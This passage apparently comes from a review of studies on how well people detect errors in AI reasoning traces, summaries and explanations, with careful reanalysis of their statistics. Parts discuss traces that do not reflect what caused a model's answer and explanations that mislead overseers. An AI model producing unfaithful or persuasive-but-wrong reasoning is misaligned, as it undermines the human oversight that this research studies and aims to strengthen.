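| Ordered subproblems | 24/26 (92.3%) | 5/24 (20.8%) | 19/21 (90.5%) | 19/26 (73.1%) |
| Reusable template | 26/27 (96.3%) | 4/23 (17.4%) | 12/23 (52.2%) | 12/27 (44.4%) |

The majority vote has more judgements because participants judged its chains separately. The two localisation columns differ because Lim and colleagues counted only readers who named a step, leaving out those who missed the error or could not decide. Plain steps score highest in both columns, but their lead over subproblems grows from 5 points to 14 in the column that counts every faulty trace.

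The hit rates are nearly the same, with plain steps the lowest. They are probably all so high partly because participants saw the same problem six times. Every sound trace ended in the right answer, so a reader who had already seen 3 bags twice would be suspicious of a trace that ended in 8. At least nine in ten of the readers who named a faulty step also thought the error changed the final answer. Random order keeps the repetition from favouring any one layout, but the repetition probably hides differences in how well the layouts reveal errors to someone who sees only one.

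### How much depends on a few answers

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, and the differences in false-alarm rates would not pass one. Readers raised 2 false alarms with plain steps and 5 with subproblems. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for that difference and about 0.42 for the difference between plain steps and the plan layout. If two more readers had objected to a sound trace in plain steps, the false-alarm rate for that format would have doubled to 15.4 percent, higher than the rates for the bare answer and the majority vote.

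Some of those false alarms may have come from readers who were undecided, because the appendix counts "I cannot determine" as flagging an error for both sound and faulty traces. On the faulty traces, nobody chose that answer for plain steps, but three people did for subproblems and three for templates. If some readers were also undecided about sound traces, the false-alarm rates of the more elaborate layouts partly measure confusion.

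The layouts do not clearly differ in sensitivity (d′) either. With the usual correction for small samples, d′ is about 2.7 for the bare answer, 2.6 for plain steps and for the majority vote, 2.5 for templates, 2.4 for plans and 2.1 for subproblems. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5, so chance could easily have produced this order.

The localisation results are stronger. Readers who named a step chose the right one 21 times out of 22 with plain steps and 12 times out of 21 with plans (p ≈ 0.004). The difference between plain steps and templates is slightly larger. With one fewer correct answer, however, plain steps would have scored 90.9 percent, almost the same as the 90.5 percent for subproblems.

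Even the low p-values overstate the evidence, because the tests treat every judgement as independent. Each layout had only six to nine problems with an injected error, and most of the faulty traces had about three or four readers each. The nine wrong choices in the plan layout could have come from two or three traces in which everybody picked the neighbouring step. Another result suggests that individual traces had a large influence. None of the 12 readers who found the faulty step in a plan trace described the type of error as the researchers had labelled it, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

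If plans and templates do make errors harder to locate, one reason may be that they state the same operation twice. Suppose the baker's plan says to divide by 4 and the solution then divides 9 by 4. A reader may reasonably blame either line, but only the one where the researchers put the error counts as correct. The number of steps also matters, because a reader guessing among three steps will be right more often than one guessing among eight, and the layouts did not all have the same number.

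The mix of problems also differed between layouts, because only two of the six had faulty traces for HotPotQA. If participants were spread evenly over the benchmarks, about two thirds of the sound traces in the other four layouts came from HotPotQA, but none of the faulty ones did. The false-alarm rates for those four layouts would then mostly reflect how people judge reasoning about documents, while the hit rates would reflect how they judge arithmetic and puzzles.

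The scores for the bare answer are also odd, because an answer without reasoning has no steps in which to place an error. Yet 25 people named a faulty step in this layout, and ten of them chose the wrong one, so at least some of these answers had several steps. GPT-5 apparently included reasoning without being prompted to. The row is better read as short reasoning than as an answer alone.

### What people preferred

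Lim and colleagues asked 50 participants which layout was most helpful overall. Thirteen chose the plan, 11 chose plain steps, 11 chose subproblems, seven chose templates, three chose the bare answer and none chose the majority vote. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred planning and decomposition although plain steps worked better, but only two more participants chose the plan than chose plain steps.

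The paper also claims that people rated subproblems best for catching mistakes and then saw more nonexistent errors in them than in any other layout. Its survey results on the ratings are mixed. When asked which layout made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain steps and 9 chose subproblems. Subproblems came first for finding where the reasoning went wrong, with 13 votes to 10, and readers were in fact good at locating errors in them. They also came first for evaluating a solution critically instead of accepting it, with 16 votes to 6 for plain steps.

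The mismatch was clearest for confidence. Sixteen people said the plan made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 15 chose subproblems, and only 4 chose plain steps. A plan can reassure people even when it is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people using an AI agent that writes a plan and then carries it out. Some participants did not notice that the agent had chosen an itinerary that conflicted with the task's requirements.

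Lim and colleagues also warn that people trust the preferred layouts highly but are not very willing to verify them. However, on a scale from 1 ("would definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify"), the plan averaged 2.64 and plain steps 2.44, both on the verifying side of the midpoint. Individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points. Plain steps received the highest rating for reliance, 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the plan. The researchers injected errors only for the error-detection task, so these ratings can't show whether people trusted bad reasoning too much.

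### Which steps matter

A layout might also help overseers decide where to look. To test this, Lim and colleagues asked people which step was most important for the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact or check. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance. For the most important step, α ranged from 0.11 for templates to 0.37 for the majority vote. For the supporting step, it was 0.48 for the bare answer, 0.07 for plain steps and 0.05 for subproblems.

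People may have disagreed about which steps mattered because the text gave little indication of it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measured how much each step in a trace influenced the model's answer, then tested whether the influential steps could be identified from the text. They could be identified reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right, and the traces in this part of Lim and colleagues' experiment had right answers. Disagreement about importance also need not prevent people from finding errors, since plain steps had one of the lowest scores for agreement and the highest for localisation.

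Participants also had to say where the reasoning changed to a different approach. The share who picked a step instead of "none" or "not sure" was 45 percent for majority vote, 60 percent for plans and 64 percent for templates. Lim and colleagues treat picking any step as recognising a shift, even if nothing changed there.

Plans may be more useful in much longer traces, where readers need help finding the relevant steps. In one session reported in *When the Chain Breaks*, a participant with a 97-step trace filtered the display to steps labelled as plans, results and answers, then traced the error back from the final answer. Lim and colleagues' participants chose among at most ten steps, few enough to read them all.

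### When splitting a problem up helps

Other studies provide better evidence for subproblems. An early one, *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022), asked 50 people to judge whether an AI system had answered HotPotQA questions correctly. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could not see the source text. Participants judged correctly 58.2 percent of the time when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5 percent when they also saw two simpler questions with the system's answers. Showing the simpler questions without answers did not help. The system got the simpler questions wrong more often when it got the main one wrong, so its answers to them gave people something to check.

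*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Twenty students who knew SQL, the standard language for querying databases, checked queries that an AI model had written. Each student checked one query whole and another split into blocks, with a sentence stating what each block should do. The analysis covers 17 judgements of each kind. When the query was faulty, students caught the error in 10 of 11 cases with blocks, compared with 4 of 11 with whole queries. In 9 of the 10 rejections with blocks, they pointed to the faulty block or one that used its result. The difference in errors caught has a p-value of about 0.02, but the study used only four different faulty queries.

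Students rejected none of the six correct queries they saw in either form. Six queries are too few to rule out false alarms, because students who wrongly rejected almost 40 percent of correct queries would still reject none out of six about one time in twenty.

An AI model described each block from the user's question and the blocks that used its result, without seeing the block's code. A student could therefore compare what the step should do with what it did. In Lim and colleagues' subproblem layout, by contrast, GPT-5 wrote both the questions and the answers. If it had left out the question of how many rolls were left, the baker's remaining subproblems could each be correct while the final answer was wrong.

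Splitting also gives a reader more chances to object. If someone wrongly rejects 5 percent of sound steps, and rejects the whole explanation whenever one step looks wrong, they will reject about 19 percent of sound explanations that have four independent steps. When Zhang and colleagues had AI models check queries, splitting the queries into about eight blocks raised the share of faulty queries caught by 27 to 35 percentage points but lowered the share of correct queries accepted by 29 to 35 points. People may show the same pattern, which could explain why subproblems had the most false alarms in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

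Checking each block separately can also miss errors that come from how the blocks combine. In one query, an early block kept some unmatched rows and a later block turned each of them into an extra result. Each block looked right on its own, and the AI model found the error only when it checked the whole query. Rejecting a query if either the block check or the whole-query check found a fault caught 110 of 243 errors, compared with 97 for the block check alone, with at most two more false alarms.

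### Correcting an answer known to be wrong

After finding an error, an overseer may want to tell the model how to fix it. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested which layouts make this easier. GPT-3.5 read a passage, wrote its reasoning in one of five layouts and answered a question using only that reasoning. The layouts were quoted sentences, quoted sentences with a comment on each, a plan built from fixed operations, subquestions, and a tree of yes-or-no questions.

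The researchers showed people wrong answers together with the right ones and asked them to say where the reasoning went wrong and how to fix it, without giving away the answer. GPT-3.5 then revised its reasoning and tried again. Because people already knew the answers were wrong, the study didn't test whether they could detect an error.

| Layout | Corrected, general passages | Corrected, medical passages |
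|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences | 29.7% | 15.0% |
| Quotations with comments | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| Plan with fixed operations | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| Subquestions | 36.5% | 14.3% |
| Tree of questions | 37.5% | 17.1% |

The plan was narrowly the best layout for general passages and the worst for medical ones. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that its fixed operations left no room for objections such as a missing control group, whereas a free-text comment can easily include them. But these figures come from 98 general and 111 medical questions that the model had answered wrongly in all five layouts. On questions that it got wrong in only three layouts, subquestions did best for general passages, at 72.7 percent, and quoted sentences moved from last place to second.

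People found it easiest to write feedback on quoted sentences, but that feedback was not the most effective. The correction rates also depend on how well the model follows instructions. GPT-3.5 incorporated people's feedback in only 49 to 71 percent of its revisions, so a layout with a low correction rate did not necessarily lead people to write poor feedback.

The layout also affected how often the model was right. Before any feedback, it answered 70.2 percent of the medical questions correctly when it used quotations with comments, and 46.7 percent when it used a tree of questions. Changing the layout can therefore change how many errors an overseer has to find, as well as how easy they are to see.

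## Full reasoning traces, summaries and bare answers

Some AI systems show people the model's full reasoning trace, others show a short summary, and early chatbots gave only the answer. A full trace gives an overseer more to check, but it takes longer to read and may make a wrong answer seem well considered. In the largest experiment comparing these formats, people solved no more problems with a summary than with the answer alone. They solved fewer with a full trace, although its length may not be the reason.

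### An assistant that was right half the time

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. One problem asked which of five statements most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. For each problem, participants had to consult an AI in a chat window at least once and could ask as many further questions as they liked. The researchers preregistered the experiment, committing to their design and predictions in advance.

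One group of 187 people saw only the AI's answers. Another 189 saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer. The remaining 183 saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI answered five out of ten correctly in every group, so a person who copied all its answers could expect to score about 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
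|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Mean confidence minus share correct | 18.9 points | 22.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that showing either a full trace or a summary would raise scores. Instead, the full-trace group scored about 0.7 problems lower than the other two groups, a statistically significant difference, and the summary had no detectable effect. The margin of error on the comparison between summaries and bare answers is about 0.3 problems either way, so a summary could have raised scores by at most about a quarter of a problem out of ten.

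The total scores show only the minimum number of the AI's errors that people caught. Accepting the AI's right answers could earn a person at most 5 points, so people who saw bare answers must have replaced at least 1.2 of the five wrong answers with the right one, on average. The minimum is 1.1 for summaries and 0.5 for full traces. The true numbers are higher if people also rejected some right answers.

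People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Their estimates were barely related to their scores, with a correlation of about 0.1 in each group, too weak to distinguish from zero. After each problem, they also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. The Brier score is the average squared gap between that confidence, as a proportion, and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). All three groups had a worse average score than the 0.25 someone would get by choosing 50 every time.

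The full-trace group's estimates of its own performance and its confidence ratings were about the same as the other groups', so the results don't support the paper's claim that full traces inflate people's confidence in their performance. The full-trace group overestimated itself by more because it scored lower, and anything else that lowered its scores would have had the same effect. All three groups were about equally good at being more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

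Both kinds of reasoning raised trust in the AI by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, but neither raised scores. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that traces and summaries led people to trust wrong answers. It is also unsafe to rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they check. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking more when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

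### Two other differences between the groups

Because GPT-5 offers only summaries of its reasoning, Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model with visible traces, for the full-trace group and GPT-5 for the other two. They matched the two models' scores on the ten problems but could not match how clear the models' writing was or how persuasive their arguments for wrong answers were. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and about a third of the full-trace group described using the AI as a guide in this way. If gpt-oss-20b gave worse help in those conversations, the group's scores would have fallen even if the length of the trace made no difference.

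The button that revealed the AI's answer is another problem. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped people, because it gave them time to form their own view first, and that the harm from full traces is therefore probably larger than it looks. That is plausible but untested. People could also move on without pressing the button, and then had to work out the AI's answer from the trace.

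The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. But after every problem, the summary group, unlike the answer-only group, rated how useful the reasoning was and whether it matched the answer. Those questions may have affected how much people trusted the AI. They also account for some of the extra time the summary group took. That group averaged 59 minutes, compared with 43 for the answer-only group and 51 for the full-trace group.

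People's descriptions of what they did suggest why seeing more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. About 35 percent of the full-trace group mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28 percent of the summary group. Only a minority of each group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning (21 percent of the full-trace group and 29 percent of the summary group). Chance could explain these differences between the groups. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten them.

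### Longer explanations from the same model

A proper test of length has to vary it without changing the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The explanations were generated after the answers, so the experiment tested the length of justifications, not reasoning traces.

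In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. For a given answer, some saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

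Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent is chance. It was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with no explanation, and their analysis moderately favours no real difference. In signal detection terms, the longer explanations shifted response bias towards acceptance and left sensitivity close to zero.

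These participants had little chance of checking the content. They also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, and agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50 percent were not detectably better at judging the answers, though someone who knows the subject might get more out of a longer explanation.

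The probability that a model assigned internally to its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 75 to 78 percent of the time, while people who read the model's ordinary explanations did so only 59 to 60 percent of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the judgements in which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with ordinary explanations. They did not give more correct answers of their own, because knowing that an answer is doubtful is not enough to find a better one. The warning could still be useful to an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer.

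### Timing and certainty

Interfaces also differ in when they show reasoning. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three timings with 68 people who checked simple factual claims. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the person pressed a button. Each person saw six answers, half of them with flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

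Timing made no significant difference to trust, confidence or how often people accepted the answer. But this is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter, because with only 22 or 23 people per option, the experiment would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.4 points on its five-point trust scale.

The AI's expressed certainty had a clearer effect. People accepted 96 percent of answers when the AI expressed certainty about its reasoning, 84 percent when it expressed doubt, and 91 percent when it expressed neither. They accepted 94 percent of answers with sound reasoning and 86 percent with flawed reasoning. Adding one sentence of certainty or doubt therefore changed people's decisions at least as much as an error in the reasoning did.

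However, the acceptance rates do not measure error detection, because the AI gave the same answer whether its reasoning was sound or flawed. In one example, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. In the flawed version, it places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and reaches the right conclusion, so a reader could notice the mistake and still be right to accept the answer.

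In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 participants each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about an image and a short scenario, then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. With hedged wording, 50.4 percent reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 40.5 percent for confident wording. Trust in the AI hardly changed with the wording.

The paper takes this to mean that confident wording reduces error detection. It describes the figures as averages over explanations with errors, but they appear to include sound explanations too. People flagged 39.4 percent of explanations with a missing step, 69.0 percent of those with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, which averages about 58 percent. The average falls to roughly the 46 percent reported for the three wordings only if it includes the sound explanations,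 of which people flagged 15.5 percent. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to object in general, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that a change in willingness doesn't fully explain it.

The low detection rate for missing steps is a particular problem for summaries. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for missing steps, compared with 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details, using the rate at which people flagged sound explanations as the false-alarm rate. Summaries leave out steps on purpose, so readers cannot easily tell whether the model skipped a necessary step or the summary didn't mention it.

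### Which sentences influenced later ones

Some overseers want to know why a model gave an answer, as well as whether it is right. If a model gives dangerous advice, for example, they may read its trace to find out what led to it. To do this, they need to recognise which parts of the trace influenced what came after.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. They collected 30 traces in which two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved school arithmetic problems. To measure influence, they deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model generate the later sentence again. They set the model to always choose its most probable next word, so that any change came from the deletion, not chance.

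Another AI model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the later one, and 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced it. It also showed how the target sentence would have begun without the influential one. Participants chose correctly 29.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The best participant reached 48 percent. Neither a science background, experience with AI, nor spending longer on a question made a detectable difference.

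Combining people's answers helped only a little. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of them (40 percent). The abstract gives 42 percent, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 produces that figure. Ten correct is not clearly better than guessing, which would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was a filler sentence, a proposal to break the problem down step by step. Without it, the model's next sentence began with the question of what to find first. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a more obvious choice, but deleting it did not change the target, presumably because the model still had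 the original problem in its input.

In another question, the target sentence was that a 100 percent increase means doubling. Most people chose an earlier sentence that made the same point, but the influential one was that repairs had raised a house's value by 150 percent.

These examples also show the limits of the deletion test. When two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so neither is counted as an influence even if the model used both. Deleting a filler sentence can change which step the model takes next without changing how it solves the problem. The participants who chose the restated problem may have understood the arithmetic, even though they could not predict how deleting a sentence would affect the model's next step.

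People also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8 percent) than on Qwen3's (20.9 percent, which is worse than guessing). Qwen3's traces must have drawn readers to the wrong sentences. But there were about 25 questions per model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures how much each step matters without deleting any. The researchers stopped a trace after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step matters if adding it changes that share. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. The share didn't change the first time, but it rose from about 52 to 94 percent the second time, when the model found a sign error in a point's position.

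This method can also miss steps that the argument logically needs, because every step scores zero if the model would reach the same answer from any point in the trace. The study also used AI models, not people, as judges, and they could hardly pick out the steps that mattered when the answer was right.

### Errors that did not cause the answer

A reader can correctly find a mistake in a trace but wrongly conclude that it caused the answer. For example, Sun and colleagues prepared the flawed reasoning about Miami to accompany an answer they already had, so the mistake of placing Miami in California cannot have influenced that answer.

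In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settled on an answer while writing a reasoning trace. They trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through the trace. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, they had another AI model read the same partial traces and report whether each pointed to an answer yet.

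On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods could often predict the final answer near the start of the trace, long before the text revealed it. Stopping early cut up to 80 percent of the text with similar accuracy. If the answer was already settled, a mistake halfway through the trace probably didn't produce it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and its text moved towards the answer at about the same pace, so a mistake in the text was more likely to matter. GPT-OSS's internal activity still reached the answer before its text did on these questions, but the gap was smaller than on the general-knowledge ones.

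The real cause of an answer may also lie outside the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports an experiment in which a small model judged 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint suggesting an answer. With the hint, it gave the suggested answer 95 percent of the time, and the share of traces in which at least one step changed the likely answer fell from 58 to 15 percent. A reader could find faulty arguments in many of the other traces, but correcting them would probably not have changed the model's judgement.

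Finding mistakes is still useful. An overseer who sees that the museum trace charges children the adult price has good reason to reject both the reasoning and the 35 euros, however the model reached that answer. To find out whether the mistake produced the 35, someone would have to correct that step and let the model continue from there several times. If it usually reached 23, the mistake mattered, but if it kept returning to 35, something else would be the cause.

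## Explanations that argue one side or both

A post-hoc explanation can argue only for the model's answer, as chatbots usually do when asked to justify themselves, or it can argue both sides. A two-sided explanation resembles a debate between two AI speakers, except that one model writes both arguments, without rebuttals.

In several experiments, people who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only one. In two of these experiments, they also rejected more right answers, and they were about as good or only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

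### Readers who could not check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* makes the broadest comparison, testing both kinds of explanation alongside reasoning traces, summaries and bare answers. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Participants said they knew the answer immediately only about a tenth of the time.

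Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each one they judged correctly. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were chosen at random. Twenty-five people saw each format, which gave about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones per format.

The trace was DeepSeek-R1's own, and GPT-4o mini summarised it in under 250 words. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations from the question and answer, without the trace. The one-sided version explained in up to 250 words why the answer was correct, and the two-sided version had up to 250 words for each side.

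| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

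The paper does not give d′ or c, but both can be calculated from the acceptance rates. A higher c means people were more inclined to accept answers.

According to the abstract, reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not support this. People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. They were also slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the two-sided explanation. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did, and chance could easily explain that 4-point increase.

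Two other claims in the paper conflict with its figures. It says that only with the two-sided explanation did people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the bare answer, but the same was true of the summary. It also says that traces and post-hoc explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3 percent, and between 40.9 and 43.9 percent for the other four formats.

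The differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so two formats would have to differ by about 0.5 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The largest difference in the table, between the bare answer and the trace, is 0.42.

The researchers also ran regressions that allowed for differences between people and between problems. In these, the one-sided group was significantly more likely than the two-sided group to accept a wrong answer (p = 0.017), while the trace, summary and answer-only groups were not. The two-sided group also judged answers significantly more accurately than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). Simple comparisons of the raw counts give weaker evidence. The one-sided group accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers and the two-sided group accepted 45 of 96, a difference with a p-value of about 0.12. The difference in accuracy has a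 p-value of about 0.15. Both results need confirmation, because regressions of this kind usually produce wider margins of error than simple comparisons, and here they produced narrower ones.

### When a missed error is worse than a false alarm

An overseer who mainly wants to avoid missing errors could still prefer the two-sided explanation, because people rejected the most wrong answers with it. Suppose readers like these check 200 answers, half of them wrong. With two-sided explanations, they would miss 47 wrong answers and reject 32 right ones, compared with 54 and 25 with traces. The two-sided format catches seven more errors but raises seven more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

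The tradeoff of using a two-sided explanation gets worse as errors become rarer. If only 100 answers in 1,000 are wrong and people behave the same way, it would help them catch seven more errors but raise about 66 more false alarms. It would then be the better choice only if missing an error were more than nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

Telling people to be more sceptical of traces might work as well as showing them both sides, though the experiment did not test this. Signal detection theory predicts that if people reading traces became sceptical enough to reject as many wrong answers as the two-sided group did, they would also reject about 31 percent of the right ones, compared with 32 percent in the two-sided group.

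With the two-sided explanation, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones than they did with a bare answer. But they still accepted nearly half the wrong answers, so no format in this experiment made these readers reliable at catching errors.

The paper's sample problem suggests why arguing both sides might make people more suspicious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the sample, the AI correctly evaluates an integral. The case against its answer lists possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, but does not show that the AI made any of them. A model could write a similar list for almost any answer, right or wrong. A stronger test would require the case against to explain what is wrong with a specific step.

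### Familiarity and feeling helped

Before seeing each AI answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Their accuracy in judging the AI's answer varied as follows:

| Format | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
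| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone, presumably because they could compare it with their own. However, the percentages imply that the first column has only about 11 to 35 judgements per format, too few to rank the formats.

The paper recommends two-sided explanations for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem, and these explanations did score highest among people who thought they might solve it with time. Among people who could not solve it at all, accuracy was slightly higher with the trace, and a slightly smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong (43.9 percent, compared with 45.9 percent), but both differences could easily be due to chance. The last column is the most relevant to an overseer who depends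 entirely on the explanation, and even its best score is less than 9 points above guessing.

After each judgement, people also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of one-sided explanations, 72.4 percent of two-sided ones, 64.0 percent of summaries and 56.5 percent of traces. This order is almost the reverse of what would be expected if the ratings tracked how faithfully each format showed the AI's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations without access to the traces, so those explanations could not be based on how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answers.

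People also judged answers less accurately when they called the trace helpful. They had accepted 86.7 percent of these answers, and 55.8 percent of their judgements were correct. When they called the trace unhelpful, they had accepted 35.6 percent of the answers, and 66.7 percent of their judgements were correct. A confusing trace may be a useful warning that the model had difficulty, but people may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

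With two-sided explanations, the pattern was the opposite. People were correct 64.0 percent of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9 percent when they did not.

### Both sides without a verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, found a larger effect on wrong answers. It asked 80 people to judge 20 factual claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool each other with statements based on Wikipedia. Sixteen people saw only the claims. The others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system, a one-sided explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, GPT-3.5's arguments for and against the claim, or the passages together with the one-sided explanation.

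The one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78 percent of the claims. Si and colleagues compared people's accuracy on those claims with their accuracy on the rest:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
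| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the AI was wrong, people who read the one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help. Reading arguments for both sides removed this overreliance. It raised accuracy by 21 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the AI was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

Sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people told the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, hardly changed. The one-sided group agreed with 87 percent of the right verdicts and 65 percent of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.74. The two-sided group agreed with 73 percent of the right verdicts and 44 percent of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.76. These d′ values are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that the second argument mostly made people less likely to agree with the AI, whether the AI was right or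 wrong.

The two-sided group also differed in never seeing the AI's overall verdict. In the exam experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer. Some of the reduction in overreliance that Si and colleagues found may therefore come from hiding the verdict, which a designer could do without adding a second argument.

By these figures, one-sided explanations lead to more correct judgements overall when the AI is right more than 60 percent of the time. The one-sided group judged 74 percent of all claims correctly, but someone who always copied the AI's verdict could have expected 78 percent.

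People's comments show that in 41.8 percent of cases, they chose whichever of the two arguments seemed stronger. This worked badly when the model invented support for the wrong side. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The model repeated this ranking in its argument for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against it. It cited Wikipedia in both, so a reader without the passages had no good way to choose between them.

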